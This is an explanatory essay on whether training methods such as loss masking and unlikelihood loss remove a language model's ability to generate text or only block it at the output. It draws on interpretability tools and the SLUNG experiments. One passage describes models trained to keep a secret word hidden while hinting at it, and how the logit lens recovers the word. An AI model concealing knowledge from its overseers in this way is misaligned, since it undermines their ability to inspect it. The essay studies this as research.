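# Missing Knowledge or Blocked Output: Where a Language Model's Ability to Generate Resides

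## The question and the parts of the model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary training teaches it both to make use of a given kind of text in its input and to write text of that kind. Developers sometimes want only the first ability. A moderation tool has to recognise abuse but should not produce it, and a publisher may accept a model that can discuss a novel but object to one that prints its chapters. Several training methods appear to separate the two abilities, judging by what the models write, but it is harder to establish what happens inside the network. The internal state needed to produce the text may never have formed, training may have destroyed it, or it may still be there with only its path to the output blocked. The difference matters in practice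 because a blocked ability may return after a little further training, while a missing one would have to develop from scratch.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 1B, on facts about invented authors. The authors' names stayed visible in the training text, but the model was not trained to predict them. Afterwards it could answer questions about these people but almost never named them. When asked about the novelist Roshni Rahman, for example, it began its reply with "She" and correctly gave her genre as chick lit. Names appeared in about 4% of its answers, against 34% after ordinary training on the same text, even though the model only had to copy the name from the question. The answers alone don't show whether the model lacks an internal state that leads to the name or has one that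 the last steps of its computation block.

### From tokens to a chosen word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token of the input with a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. Each layer adds to the vector at every position instead of replacing it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Researchers call the vector at one position after one layer a hidden state, and the running sum across layers the residual stream.

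The last step, from hidden state to output, is the readout. The model rescales the final vector (the final normalisation), which gives a vector h, and multiplies h by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row u_v for every token v in the vocabulary, and the product gives each token a score, its logit:

logit_v = u_v · h

The dot product is large when h has a large component in the direction of u_v. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p_v = exp(logit_v) / Σ_w exp(logit_w), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program that runs the model either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

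For two candidate answers a and b, the margin m is the difference of their logits, (u_a − u_b) · h, and the odds of a over b are exp(m). A margin of 3 makes a about twenty times as likely as b, and a margin of 7 makes it about eleven hundred times as likely. With a margin of 7, b could fail to appear in hundreds of samples and still have a definite place in the model's ranking.

Only the part of h that lies along u_a − u_b affects the margin, so in GPT-2 the choice between a and b depends on one direction out of 1,600. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, apply this to multiple-choice questions, where three directions determine which of four options leads. Information elsewhere in the final state cannot directly change the order of the options. In an earlier layer it still could, since later layers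 can move it into one of those three directions.

### Understanding and generating as things to measure

Understanding and generation can be defined here by what a model does, without reference to minds. A model understands a kind of text to the extent that, given the text as input, it can classify it, answer questions about it, or use it to predict what follows. It generates a kind of text to the extent that it gives that text high probability as the continuation. Wang and colleagues state their training goal in these terms, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. They want high perplexity on risky passages and low perplexity on the harmless passages that follow them.

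Probability is a better measure of generative capacity than a count of outputs. Greedy decoding shows only the most probable token at each step, and a sample of a few dozen answers tends to miss anything rarer than a few per cent. Probability also depends on the context. A model may be very unlikely to produce a sentence after a polite question but fairly likely to produce it after two paragraphs in the same style, so a claim that a model "cannot" write something should state which prompts were used.

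A model can have one of the two abilities without the other because training uses a token both as a target to predict and as context for later predictions, and developers can treat these roles differently. Loss masking leaves a token in the context but removes the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for predicting it, which is why the authors' names are missing from the answers above. An unlikelihood loss goes further and adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for a marked token, where p is the probability the model gives it, so the penalty grows with p. Developers commonly turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant by post-training on answers only, which computes the loss on the assistant's replies and uses users' messages purely as context. Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove particular knowledge or abilities.

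Before unlearning, a model could produce the material, so it is reasonable to suspect that much of the machinery for producing it survives. If masking was applied from the start of training, however, the model may never have developed an ability that could be blocked.

### Four places where generation can fail

Researchers use several methods to examine a model's internals. A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into a distribution over vocabulary tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to states from earlier layers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from hidden states. Steering changes the hidden states while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of a chosen direction (x + αd). Activation patching copies hidden states from one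 run or model into another to see how the output changes. Relearning means fine-tuning a model until a suppressed ability returns, usually to measure how much training this takes.

The simplest failure is absence, where no hidden state carries the information the output needs. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters a list of moves by an ant on a grid and asked whether the ant ends at a given spot. The model answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin between YES and NO separated true endpoints from false ones with an AUC of 0.54, and a probe reached 0.58. (AUC is the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The model had apparently not computed where the ant was, so no repair at the output could help. If a suppressed name were absent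 in this sense, the model would still have the pieces of the name, which are ordinary tokens with rows in the unembedding matrix, but it would lack a hidden state that points to them at the right moment.

Alternatively, the state carries the information in directions that the readout does not use, which is called misalignment. Peng and Nuchged found a case of this in speech models. They gave Phi-4-MM, a Microsoft model, recordings of acted speech and asked it to name the emotion from four options. It was right 27.9% of the time, barely above chance. The best linear rule they could fit to its four option logits reached 35.4%, while a linear rule fitted to the whole hidden state at the same position reached 72.2%, so most of the state's information about emotion did not reach the logits.

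Whether this is a blocked ability is open to dispute. Peng and Nuchged tested five speech models on two collections of recordings. They replaced the informative directions outside the readout with those from another clip, in which the same speaker said the same words with a different emotion. Beyond the changes caused by replacing random directions, this changed at most about 2% of answers. Replacing the readout's own directions changed up to 36%. So although a trained classifier could find the emotion outside the readout, the rest of the network made little use of that signal. It looks more like unused information than a finished answer that the model is blocked from giving, though the edit touched only four directions and the signal may be spread over more.

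An offset is an easier fault to correct. The information reaches the logits, but a constant disadvantage keeps the right token from being chosen. The 0.6-billion-parameter model from the ant experiment also judged 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and again answered YES to all. This time the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations on the YES side of zero, so no case crossed to NO. When Villuri and colleagues subtracted one fitted constant from the margin, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

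Finally, an earlier mechanism can divert the computation in some contexts but not others. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence announcing a harmful purpose came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. But a second feature, linked to refusal, had weakened the attention heads' focus on that option, so they often passed the wrong letter to the output. Turning down this second feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

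Diversion also occurs on prompts that don't mention harm. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 2 models that becomes active on names the model has no facts about. Adding this direction to the chat model's activations made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. The direction suppresses the attention heads that normally carry facts from the name to the position where the answer forms. A probe at that last position could therefore fail to find facts that are present a few tokens earlier, and someone who looked only there would wrongly conclude that the model lacks them.

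Each fault should leave its own pattern across the instruments:

| Fault | Lens | Probe | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Target tokens rank low in every layer | No better than a classifier that sees only the input text | No direction brings out the specific content | Needs about as much data as a model that never met the material |
| Misalignment | Little or nothing, since the logit lens uses the same rows as the readout | Clearly better than the logits | Works if it moves the information into the readout's directions, and may do nothing otherwise | Little data, and the gain extends to items outside the training set |
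| Offset | Target ranks high up to the last layer without coming first | Only slightly better than the logits | A constant push towards the target token is enough | A handful of examples |
| Diversion | Target visible in middle layers, or only in contexts without the trigger | Succeeds at earlier layers or positions, may fail at the last | Removing the trigger's direction restores the output, adding it suppresses harmless outputs | Little data, possibly on unrelated subjects |

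The table separates faults that can occur together in real models. Peng and Nuchged found information lost both before the logits and between logits and answer in all ten of their combinations of model and recordings. Villuri and colleagues show that comparing probe and margin is enough to tell absence, misalignment and offset apart for yes-or-no answers, but free text has no such pair of tokens. Absence is also always inferred from a lack of evidence, and a failed steering attempt may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong direction.

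In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In one model, the logit lens showed the word "smile" with high probability around layers 30 to 37, although the word never appeared in the output. Across all their models, the lens's top guess matched the secret word in at least one of ten attempts for only 35% of models, and its top five guesses included the word at least once for 75%. Failing to find a word with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

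### Present to which reader

So far "carries the information" has sounded like a yes-or-no matter. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain why it cannot be. An encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, and a reader with unlimited computing power could recover all of it. A reader without the key or the time gets nothing. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader may use:

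I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can achieve without access to X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with access to X. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two equals Shannon's mutual information, which no processing of X can increase. If V is restricted, processing can increase the difference. For example, decrypting a message makes it more useful to an ordinary reader without adding content. The layers of a transformer do something similar when they put a fact into a form that the next step can use.

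For the question of whether generation is missing or blocked, a claim that information is "present" in the model is informative only if it specifies the reader, meaning whatever extracts that information. An unlimited reader could find the name in the question about Roshni Rahman from the first layer on, because the name is in the input. The unembedding matrix is a very limited reader because it is fixed and linear. A probe is usually linear too, but researchers fit it to labelled examples. The model's later layers are nonlinear and can combine several positions. Fine-tuning is the most powerful of these, since it may rewrite the weights.

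How much information a probe can recover from a model depends on what the probe reads. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and number of background objects, which the question didn't mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly held information that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. As the probes were given more of the top logits, they also recovered details that the question hadn't asked about, such as the object's size and material.

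In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For a factual question, they take all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer and count the share in which the correct one scores higher. The score can come from the model's token probabilities or from a linear classifier on its hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the classifier does better than every score based on token probabilities. In three open models, the classifier did better by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

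## What the training objective predicts

Training changes a model only through the loss, so a prediction about masked text should start from the loss. The loss determines which output probabilities training favours in each context, but it constrains the hidden states behind them much less, because different internal computations can produce the same probabilities.

### One token in two streams

Ordinary training minimises the sum of −log p(x_i | x_<i) over all tokens x_i, where x_<i is the text before each one. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the same text as two streams, a context stream c and a target stream y:

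L = Σ_i −log p(y_i | c_<i)

With c = y = x this is the ordinary loss. A token in y has a target role: the model learns to predict it. The same token in c has a context role: the model learns to use it for later predictions. Loss masking adds a marker m_i, equal to 1 for masked tokens and 0 for all others:

L_mask = Σ_i (1 − m_i) · [−log p(x_i | x_<i)]

The mask removes a token from the target stream and leaves it in the context stream.

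To compare the two roles, Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training text, either with random tokens or with plausible but wrong words, which a small language model had ranked between 10th and 50th for that spot. The plausible words were much easier to predict for a model trained on clean text, with an average loss of 6.6 nats (the unit of −log p with natural logarithms) against 17.4 for the random tokens and 4.0 for the originals. Yuan and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large from scratch on 9 billion tokens with the corruption in the targets only, in the context only or in both, and measured how much the loss on clean text rose.

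When both the context and the targets were corrupted, plausible wrong words did about as much damage as random ones. Plausible words did less damage than random ones when only the targets were corrupted, and more when only the context was. This reversal also appeared in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in already pretrained Qwen3 models, and at a corruption rate of 3%. The differences were small, between 0.04 and 0.09 nats at the 10% rate, but in two of the settings, three repetitions with different random seeds all agreed. Another experiment separately varied how well the wrong word fitted the text before it and the text after it. A better fit with the preceding text always made the word less harmful as a target. As context, it made the word slightly less harmful if the word also fitted the following text, and more harmful if it did not.

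Yuan and colleagues tested masking directly in the same setting by removing the loss at the exact positions of the plausible wrong words. This recovered none of the damage (−13% for GPT-2 and −0.3% for SmolLM2). When they kept the loss on every token and added a learned "unreliable" vector to the input embeddings of the wrong words, they recovered 39% and 41%, respectively. Adding the vector at random positions recovered nothing (−1%), so the benefit came from marking the tokens that were wrong. Masking also removes about a tenth of all targets, which may explain why it made GPT-2 slightly worse.

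So a model still learns from masked tokens as context, even when what it learns is misleading. But the experiment measures only the prediction of clean text, so we have to use the gradient to work out how masking affects the probability of the masked tokens themselves.

### The pressure on a masked token

Gradient descent moves each logit against the derivative of the loss. At an unmasked position with target t, this derivative is

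∂loss/∂logit_v = p_v − 1 if v = t, and p_v for every other token v.

A step therefore raises the target token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. At a masked position, all the derivatives are zero. This formula is standard; the optimum, worked examples and rates that follow are original derivations from it.

Masking a token is neutral towards it only at the masked position. If the token is masked everywhere it is the target, no position raises its logit, and every position with another target lowers it slightly.

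Suppose that in some context the next token is v with probability q_v, and that the tokens in a set M are masked there. The average loss is

−Σ_{v not in M} q_v log p_v

Let Z be the total probability of the unmasked tokens. The expression is then Z times the cross-entropy between the distribution q_v/Z and the model's distribution, and a cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions agree. The optimum is therefore

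p_v = q_v / Z for unmasked tokens, and p_v = 0 for masked ones.

The masked loss is lowest when the model learns the distribution of the next token given that the next token is unmasked. For example, at the start of a sentence in a biography, a masked name might follow 30% of the time, "she" 50% and "the" 20%. Under the ordinary loss, the best probabilities are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Under the masked loss, they are 0, 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. The model that began its reply about Roshni Rahman with "She" behaved as this calculation predicts, with a permitted word taking the probability that would have gone to the name.

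No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, and the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches zero. On average the derivative for the name's logit is 0.7 p, where p is the probability the model still gives the name. If the logits in this one context could move freely under plain gradient descent, p would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Each doubling of training would add about 0.7 to the margin against the name, so reaching a margin of 7 would take about 55 times as many steps as reaching a margin of 3. In practice, optimisers rescale their steps and contexts share weights, so the pace will differ. Even so, the loss should leave the name with a low but nonzero probability.

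An unlikelihood loss adds the penalty −log(1 − p) in the 30% of cases where the name does follow. The probability left to "she" and "the" is s = 1 − p, and the best split between them is 5 to 2, whatever the size of s. Up to a constant, the average loss is then −0.7 log s with the mask and −0.7 log s − 0.3 log s = −log s with the penalty. Both are lowest at s = 1, so they have the same optimum, but the derivative with respect to the name's logit is p with the penalty and 0.7 p with the mask. This difference grows when the name follows more often. If it follows 99% of the time, the derivative is a hundred times smaller with the mask than with the penalty, although both losses are still lowest when all the probability goes to the tokens that follow in the other 1% of cases.

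In a context where only masked tokens follow, Z is zero and the two losses differ. The mask leaves no loss to minimise, so the model's behaviour there depends on what it has learned in other contexts. The unlikelihood loss still lowers the probability of the masked tokens, but it doesn't determine what should replace them. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) avoids this by adding an ordinary likelihood term for the true next token at the same position, whereas Wang and colleagues use only the penalty on risky tokens.

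Such contexts are common because they make up the inside of every masked passage. For example, after the first word of a masked name, only the rest of the name follows. Masking should therefore make a model less likely to begin a masked passage, but it has little direct effect on whether the model continues one that the prompt has begun.

Post-training on answers only is a large-scale version of the same situation. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records, with names in the inputs but never in the targets. Before and after training, they gave each model the 50 tokens preceding a name and counted exact completions. The count stayed at 6 for Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 13 to 8 for Llama 3.1 8B, and rose from 12 to 19 for Gemma 3 4B. Completions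 that matched any name in the records rose from 945 to 4,803 for Llama 3.2 3B and fell from 1,234 to 499 for Gemma 3 4B. No unmasked words compete with the names in such records, so the loss predicts neither suppression nor learning, and the mixed results are consistent with that. The results also show that a name's probability can change even when the gradient at its position is zero, because training on the answers changes weights that the model uses everywhere.

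### The state before a token and the state at it

A transformer predicts token x_k from its hidden state at position k − 1, before it has read the token. Recognising x_k involves the states at position k and later. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) split the gradient at each position i accordingly:

gradient at i = [from predicting x_{i+1}] + [from predicting x_{i+2}, x_{i+3}, …]

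The first part trains the state as a predictor. The second part reaches the state through attention from later positions and trains it as a record of the text so far. Masking x_k removes the first part at position k − 1, along with the small contribution that predicting x_k makes to the second part at earlier positions. Both parts remain at position k unless x_{k+1} is also masked. Wang and colleagues point out that a state inside a masked passage is therefore shaped only by later unmasked words whose prediction draws on it.

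A classifier that identifies a masked word from the state at the word's own position provides only weak evidence about generation, because the word's embedding entered the network there as input. The classifier would probably succeed even on a network with random weights. Evidence about generation has to come from the state before the word, preferably in a context that does not contain the word.

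In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained small language models with two separate stacks of layers, one that stores the context and one that reads this store and predicts the next token. In one such model, a linear probe on the last storing layer recovered the preceding token well, with a loss of 2.03 nats. Probes for the next token did badly on that layer across the models, with losses of 4.8 to 5.4 nats, close to the 5.24 of a predictor that knows only the current token. On the predicting stack, their losses were 3.5 to 3.7 nats. A state can thus hold a good record of what the model has read and be nearly useless for choosing the next word. An ordinary 12-layer transformer uses one vector for both jobs and switches from storing to predicting late. Its record of the preceding token was still clear at layer 10 (2.16 nats) and had largely faded by layer 12 (3.98 nats).

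Copying involves both storing context and predicting the next token. In Kim's models, attention heads in the storing stack record which token came before each position, and heads in the predicting stack search that record for a match. When Kim disabled the three strongest recording heads, the loss on tokens that the model could have copied rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats. Disabling comparison heads raised it by at most 0.020. Copying a name from a question therefore relies on states that serve as context, and masking does not stop training them for that role. A masked model should still record the name, and the suppression should act between that record and the output.

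A model may also be able to copy a text without being able to recall it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, some of which had a four-digit code that was always part of the target. If the input draft also showed the code, the models learned to copy it but could not recall it when it was missing from the input, even after many repetitions. If the draft did not show the code, recall could become reliable. The gradient formula explains this difference. Once copying brings the target's probability close to 1, p_t − 1 is close to 0, so little gradient remains to store the code in the weights. Similarly, in tests of a masked name, a question that contains the name tests copying, while one that only describes the person tests recall.

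The loss alone does not determine whether the state before a masked name encodes the name. Two models can have identical outputs, and therefore equal losses, even if the state at position k − 1 never encodes the name in one model and encodes it until the last layer cancels it in the other. The starting point of training probably matters more. If a model has already learned to predict names, lowering the name's logit at the end of the computation may be the smallest change that satisfies the masked loss. If a model is trained with the mask from the beginning, no term in the loss directly rewards encoding the name, though the model could still learn to encode it as a by-product of predicting permitted words.

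### Ordinary words, rare names and tied embeddings

Most masked text consists of tokens that the model predicts freely elsewhere. The word "you" in a masked insult is the same token as in a recipe, and the pieces of an invented name occur in other names. The rows for these tokens in the unembedding matrix get their normal training and do not change with context, so anything that makes "you" unlikely only in insults has to come from the hidden state.

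For a token that is masked everywhere, the row itself changes. At each unmasked position, gradient descent pulls the row towards the hidden state if the token is the target and pushes it away otherwise. An always-masked token is never the target at these positions, so its row is only pushed away. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) separated these movements for rare words in a six-layer model. Perplexity on rare words was almost ten times as high with the push away from states that precede common words as without it, even though the pull from the rare words' own occurrences was present in both cases.

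According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), tokens that are never the right prediction all receive similar gradient updates, so their readout rows come to share a direction. A single constant component in the hidden state can then give all of them very negative logits. One example is the control token that marks the start of a text, which models read but do not have to predict. Land and Bartolo expect its input embedding to look trained, unlike that of a token that never appears in training. An always-masked name that forms a single token should likewise have a trained-looking input embedding and a constant disadvantage at the readout. Repairing its readout row would probably not be enough to make the model generate the name, because no hidden state has been trained to point towards that row.

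Some models are tied, meaning they use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding. In these models, training updates to a masked token's output row also change its input embedding. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended tying and observed that the shared matrix develops more like an output matrix than an input matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* by comparing the original OLMo-1B, which is tied, with a later untied version. After a linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the untied output rows and 0.53 to the untied input rows. The smaller Qwen3 models, up to 4 billion parameters, are also tied. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models are untied, so suppressing a token at the output cannot directly change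 its input embedding.

In an untied model, an output row of normal length is no sign that the model ever learned to produce the token. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input row gets no gradient and weight decay can shrink it towards zero, but its output row still gets gradient updates. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, examined 291 open model repositories. In 67 of the 190 untied models and none of the 101 tied ones, they found tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input rows had almost vanished. Of 979 such tokens, 92% had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the median.

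Tying might also carry learning between a token's roles as context and as target. In *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) analysed a minimal model that predicts each token from the one before it. They proved that, under certain conditions, the tied version can predict well what follows a token that it has met only as a target. Generating a masked token would require the reverse transfer, from context to target, which their theorem does not cover. Their formula suggests a mechanism for this, though that is an inference and not one of their results. The logit of token j after token i is x_i · x_j, which is also the logit of i after j, so learning that "novelist" follows a masked name also raises the logit of the name after "novelist". The layers of a real transformer break this symmetry, so any such leak should be much weaker there.

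### What a narrow readout can and cannot prevent

A table of the logits for many contexts cannot have a rank higher than the length of the hidden state, which is much shorter than the list of logits. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the true probabilities need a sufficiently higher rank, the model must get at least one context wrong, however good its other layers are. In *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), new output layers on top of frozen models predicted noticeably worse once the layers' rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

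A narrow readout can even prevent a token from ever ranking first. If the token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can never exceed the largest of them. Greedy decoding will then never choose the token, though sampling still can. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) searched language and translation models for such tokens and found them only in limited cases, without serious consequences. Low rank doesn't make them inevitable, because two dimensions are enough to let any token rank first if the rows are spaced around a circle. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that the top token can also get the right probability to any precision. The bottleneck is therefore unlikely to explain a missing name.

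It has a larger effect on training. The gradient starts as one number per vocabulary token and passes through the unembedding matrix to reach the layers below. Godey and Artzi measured that it loses 95 to 99% of its norm in this step in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. A gradient that lowers a masked token's probability therefore reaches that token's row of the unembedding matrix in full, but the layers below receive only a weak and noisy version of it.

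Godey and Artzi also trained a model with 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on sequences that repeat a single symbol. With 131,072 different symbols, the model did not learn the task properly at any learning rate they tried. Weights that solve the task exist, and each symbol occurred about 300 times. A model can therefore fail to repeat a token for reasons unrelated to masking, and only a comparison with ordinary training on the same text can show whether masking is the cause.

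## Training models to read text they are not trained to write

The method behind the Roshni Rahman example is SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. Wang and colleagues label each training token as low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary loss. High-risk tokens get either no loss (masked SLUNG) or an unlikelihood loss, and in both versions the model can still use them as context for later tokens. The method was tested on toxic text and on invented names, and the original model's abilities differed between the two. It had seen little toxic text, but it could already copy a name from a question.

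### Toxic text

For the toxicity test, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B shortly before the end of its original training and finished the run themselves. The remaining training data was about 4 billion tokens of Dolma, a corpus whose makers had filtered out toxic documents. The team replaced part of this data with Reddit texts that fail the same filter, about 212 million tokens or 5% of the total. A classifier then scored every Reddit sentence for toxicity. Sentences totalling 97 million tokens scored below 0.0001, sentences totalling 34 million scored above 0.99, and the remaining 81 million tokens lay in between. Masked SLUNG excluded from the loss every sentence that scored above 0.0001. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalised only the sentences above 0.99 and trained normally on those in between, because penalising them had made the model slightly worse.

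The baselines were the original OLMo 1B, a model trained normally on all the Reddit text, and a model trained only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences. To measure generation, the team had each model continue 2,000 openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection with greedy decoding, and an automatic service scored the results for toxicity. To measure understanding, they trained a linear probe on last-layer hidden states to separate toxic from harmless online comments.

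Ordinary training on the toxic posts led to the most toxic continuations. The original model's continuations were the least toxic, but its hidden states gave the worst probe, and training the model on non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't improve the probe. Both versions of SLUNG produced better probes than ordinary training on the same posts, with much less toxic output. This pattern held after the team fine-tuned all the models on 150,000 instruction-following examples.

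Surprisingly, probes on models trained with SLUNG beat probes on models trained the ordinary way, even though ordinary training uses the same text and computes the loss on more of it. One possible reason is that with masking, part of the hidden state is no longer needed to predict the next word of an insult, leaving more room to record what the model has read. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

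Reading toxic sentences did not noticeably worsen the prediction of ordinary text. On unseen, non-toxic Reddit text, perplexity was 17.14 with masking and 17.19 for the model that saw only non-toxic sentences, a difference within the variation between runs. The plausible wrong words that Yuan and colleagues inserted were harmful as context, presumably because they misled the model about the text, whereas a toxic sentence really belongs to its conversation. Perplexity improved less with the unlikelihood version, from 18.78 for the original model to 17.91. The unlikelihood penalty seems to have also lowered the probability of some harmless text in the same style.

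In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, more toxic text steadily improved the probe for masked SLUNG. Toxic output also rose, though far less than with ordinary training. It can rise because the loss does little to directly constrain what the model predicts inside a toxic passage. The model also still learns the tone of heated Reddit threads from the unmasked sentences around the passage, and the classifier probably misses some toxic sentences.

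So masking may not have blocked anything in this test. OLMo 1B started with little practice in writing toxic text, and the simplest explanation of the results is that masked training added little to it. It is hard to tell how little from greedy decoding, and Wang and colleagues report perplexity only for Dolma and non-toxic Reddit text. Perplexity on unseen toxic posts would show whether the masked model predicts them better than the original.

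### Invented authors

The second test used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, for three passes, and treated only the authors' names as high-risk. They gave the model the questions and counted the answers that contained the first or last name of any invented author. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was fully correct, or at least contained some correct information not in the question.

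| Training | Answers with a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original OLMo 1B) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model knew nothing about these authors and copied their names from the questions. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards names, yet it lowered their share from 57.5% to 34.3%, so part of the drop comes from learning the style of the answers. The mask accounts for the rest, from 34.3% to 4.1%. This drop of about 30 points is much larger than the variation of about 9 points across three runs of ordinary training.

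Masking also lowered accuracy somewhat. A model that avoids names has to fail any question that asks for one, which may explain part of the drop. The questions about a named author test only one direction, from name to fact. The masked model should do much worse in the other direction, from a description to the name, because no gradient trained it to produce the name from the facts.

### Why the names disappear

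Masking reduced copying even though the mask does not penalise names, the team never trained on the questions, and OLMo 1B already tended to repeat the name. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to produce a token is enough to discourage it. The optimum of the masked loss suggests, more specifically, that permitted words take over the probability of the names. TOFU does contain such alternatives, since some answers begin with the author's name and others with words such as "As" or "Some".

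The sample answers fit this account. When asked how critics had received the work of Jaime Vasquez, the original model began its answer with the author's full name. After ordinary training, the model wrote that critics praised "Vasquez's meticulous research". After masked training, it wrote "his meticulous research", replacing the name with a permitted word and hardly changing the rest of the sentence.

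The two SLUNG losses have the same optimum wherever some permitted word can follow, and their results are close. Their accuracy differs by less than the variation between runs, and both leave a few names in the answers, as expected after a short training run. The unlikelihood loss leaves fewer, perhaps because it should push harder where a name is almost certain to follow. These results match the theory only loosely, because the optimum also requires masking to preserve the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted words. If "She" is twice as likely as "The" after ordinary training, it should still be twice as likely after masked training. Checking this would require token probabilities, but the published results are shares of answers.

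The model has probably learned to favour pronouns wherever a person's name would fit, rather than to avoid these particular names. Every author's name in the fine-tuning text was masked, and the pieces of the names also occur in other words, so a general preference for pronouns is enough to keep the loss low. If the model has learned this preference, it should also avoid the names of real authors and new names made up for the test. The published count covers only the invented authors in TOFU, so it doesn't show whether the model avoids other names too.

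Another simple test would be to start the reply with "Roshni" and let the model continue. The question still contains the full name, and fine-tuning put no direct pressure on the surname at that point. If the masked model completes the name about as readily as the original OLMo 1B, fine-tuning has blocked it from starting a name but left its ability to copy one intact. If it fails, fine-tuning has suppressed more than the loss requires.

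OLMo 1B's embeddings are tied, so it uses the same vector to read a token and to predict it. Learning to use a name as context therefore also changes how the model predicts the name's tokens, and changing their vectors enough to strongly suppress the name would damage the model's reading of it. The masked model answered many questions that depended on the name, so any such damage must have been limited. This makes it more likely that the suppression comes from the hidden state before the name than from the name's own vectors. A model with untied embeddings would allow a cleaner test.

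### Signatures and trigger phrases

In the TOFU test, the model could copy the name from the question. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested masking on text that a model can produce only from memory. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, with about 125 million parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. To 100 of these emails they added the same invented 59-token signature, which included an address and a phone number. When they prompted the model with the first 11 tokens of the signature and drew 100 samples, every sample reproduced the signature if it had not been masked in training, and none did if it had. When the prompt was only a space, the model reproduced the signature in 47% of samples without masking and 0% with it.

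The model had never seen this signature before, and because of the mask it was not trained to predict any part of it. The model most likely never learned to produce the signature. In that respect the signature resembles the toxic posts more than the names in TOFU. It is also a weak test of understanding, because it came at the end of the email, with little or no text after it that could have taught the model to use it as context.

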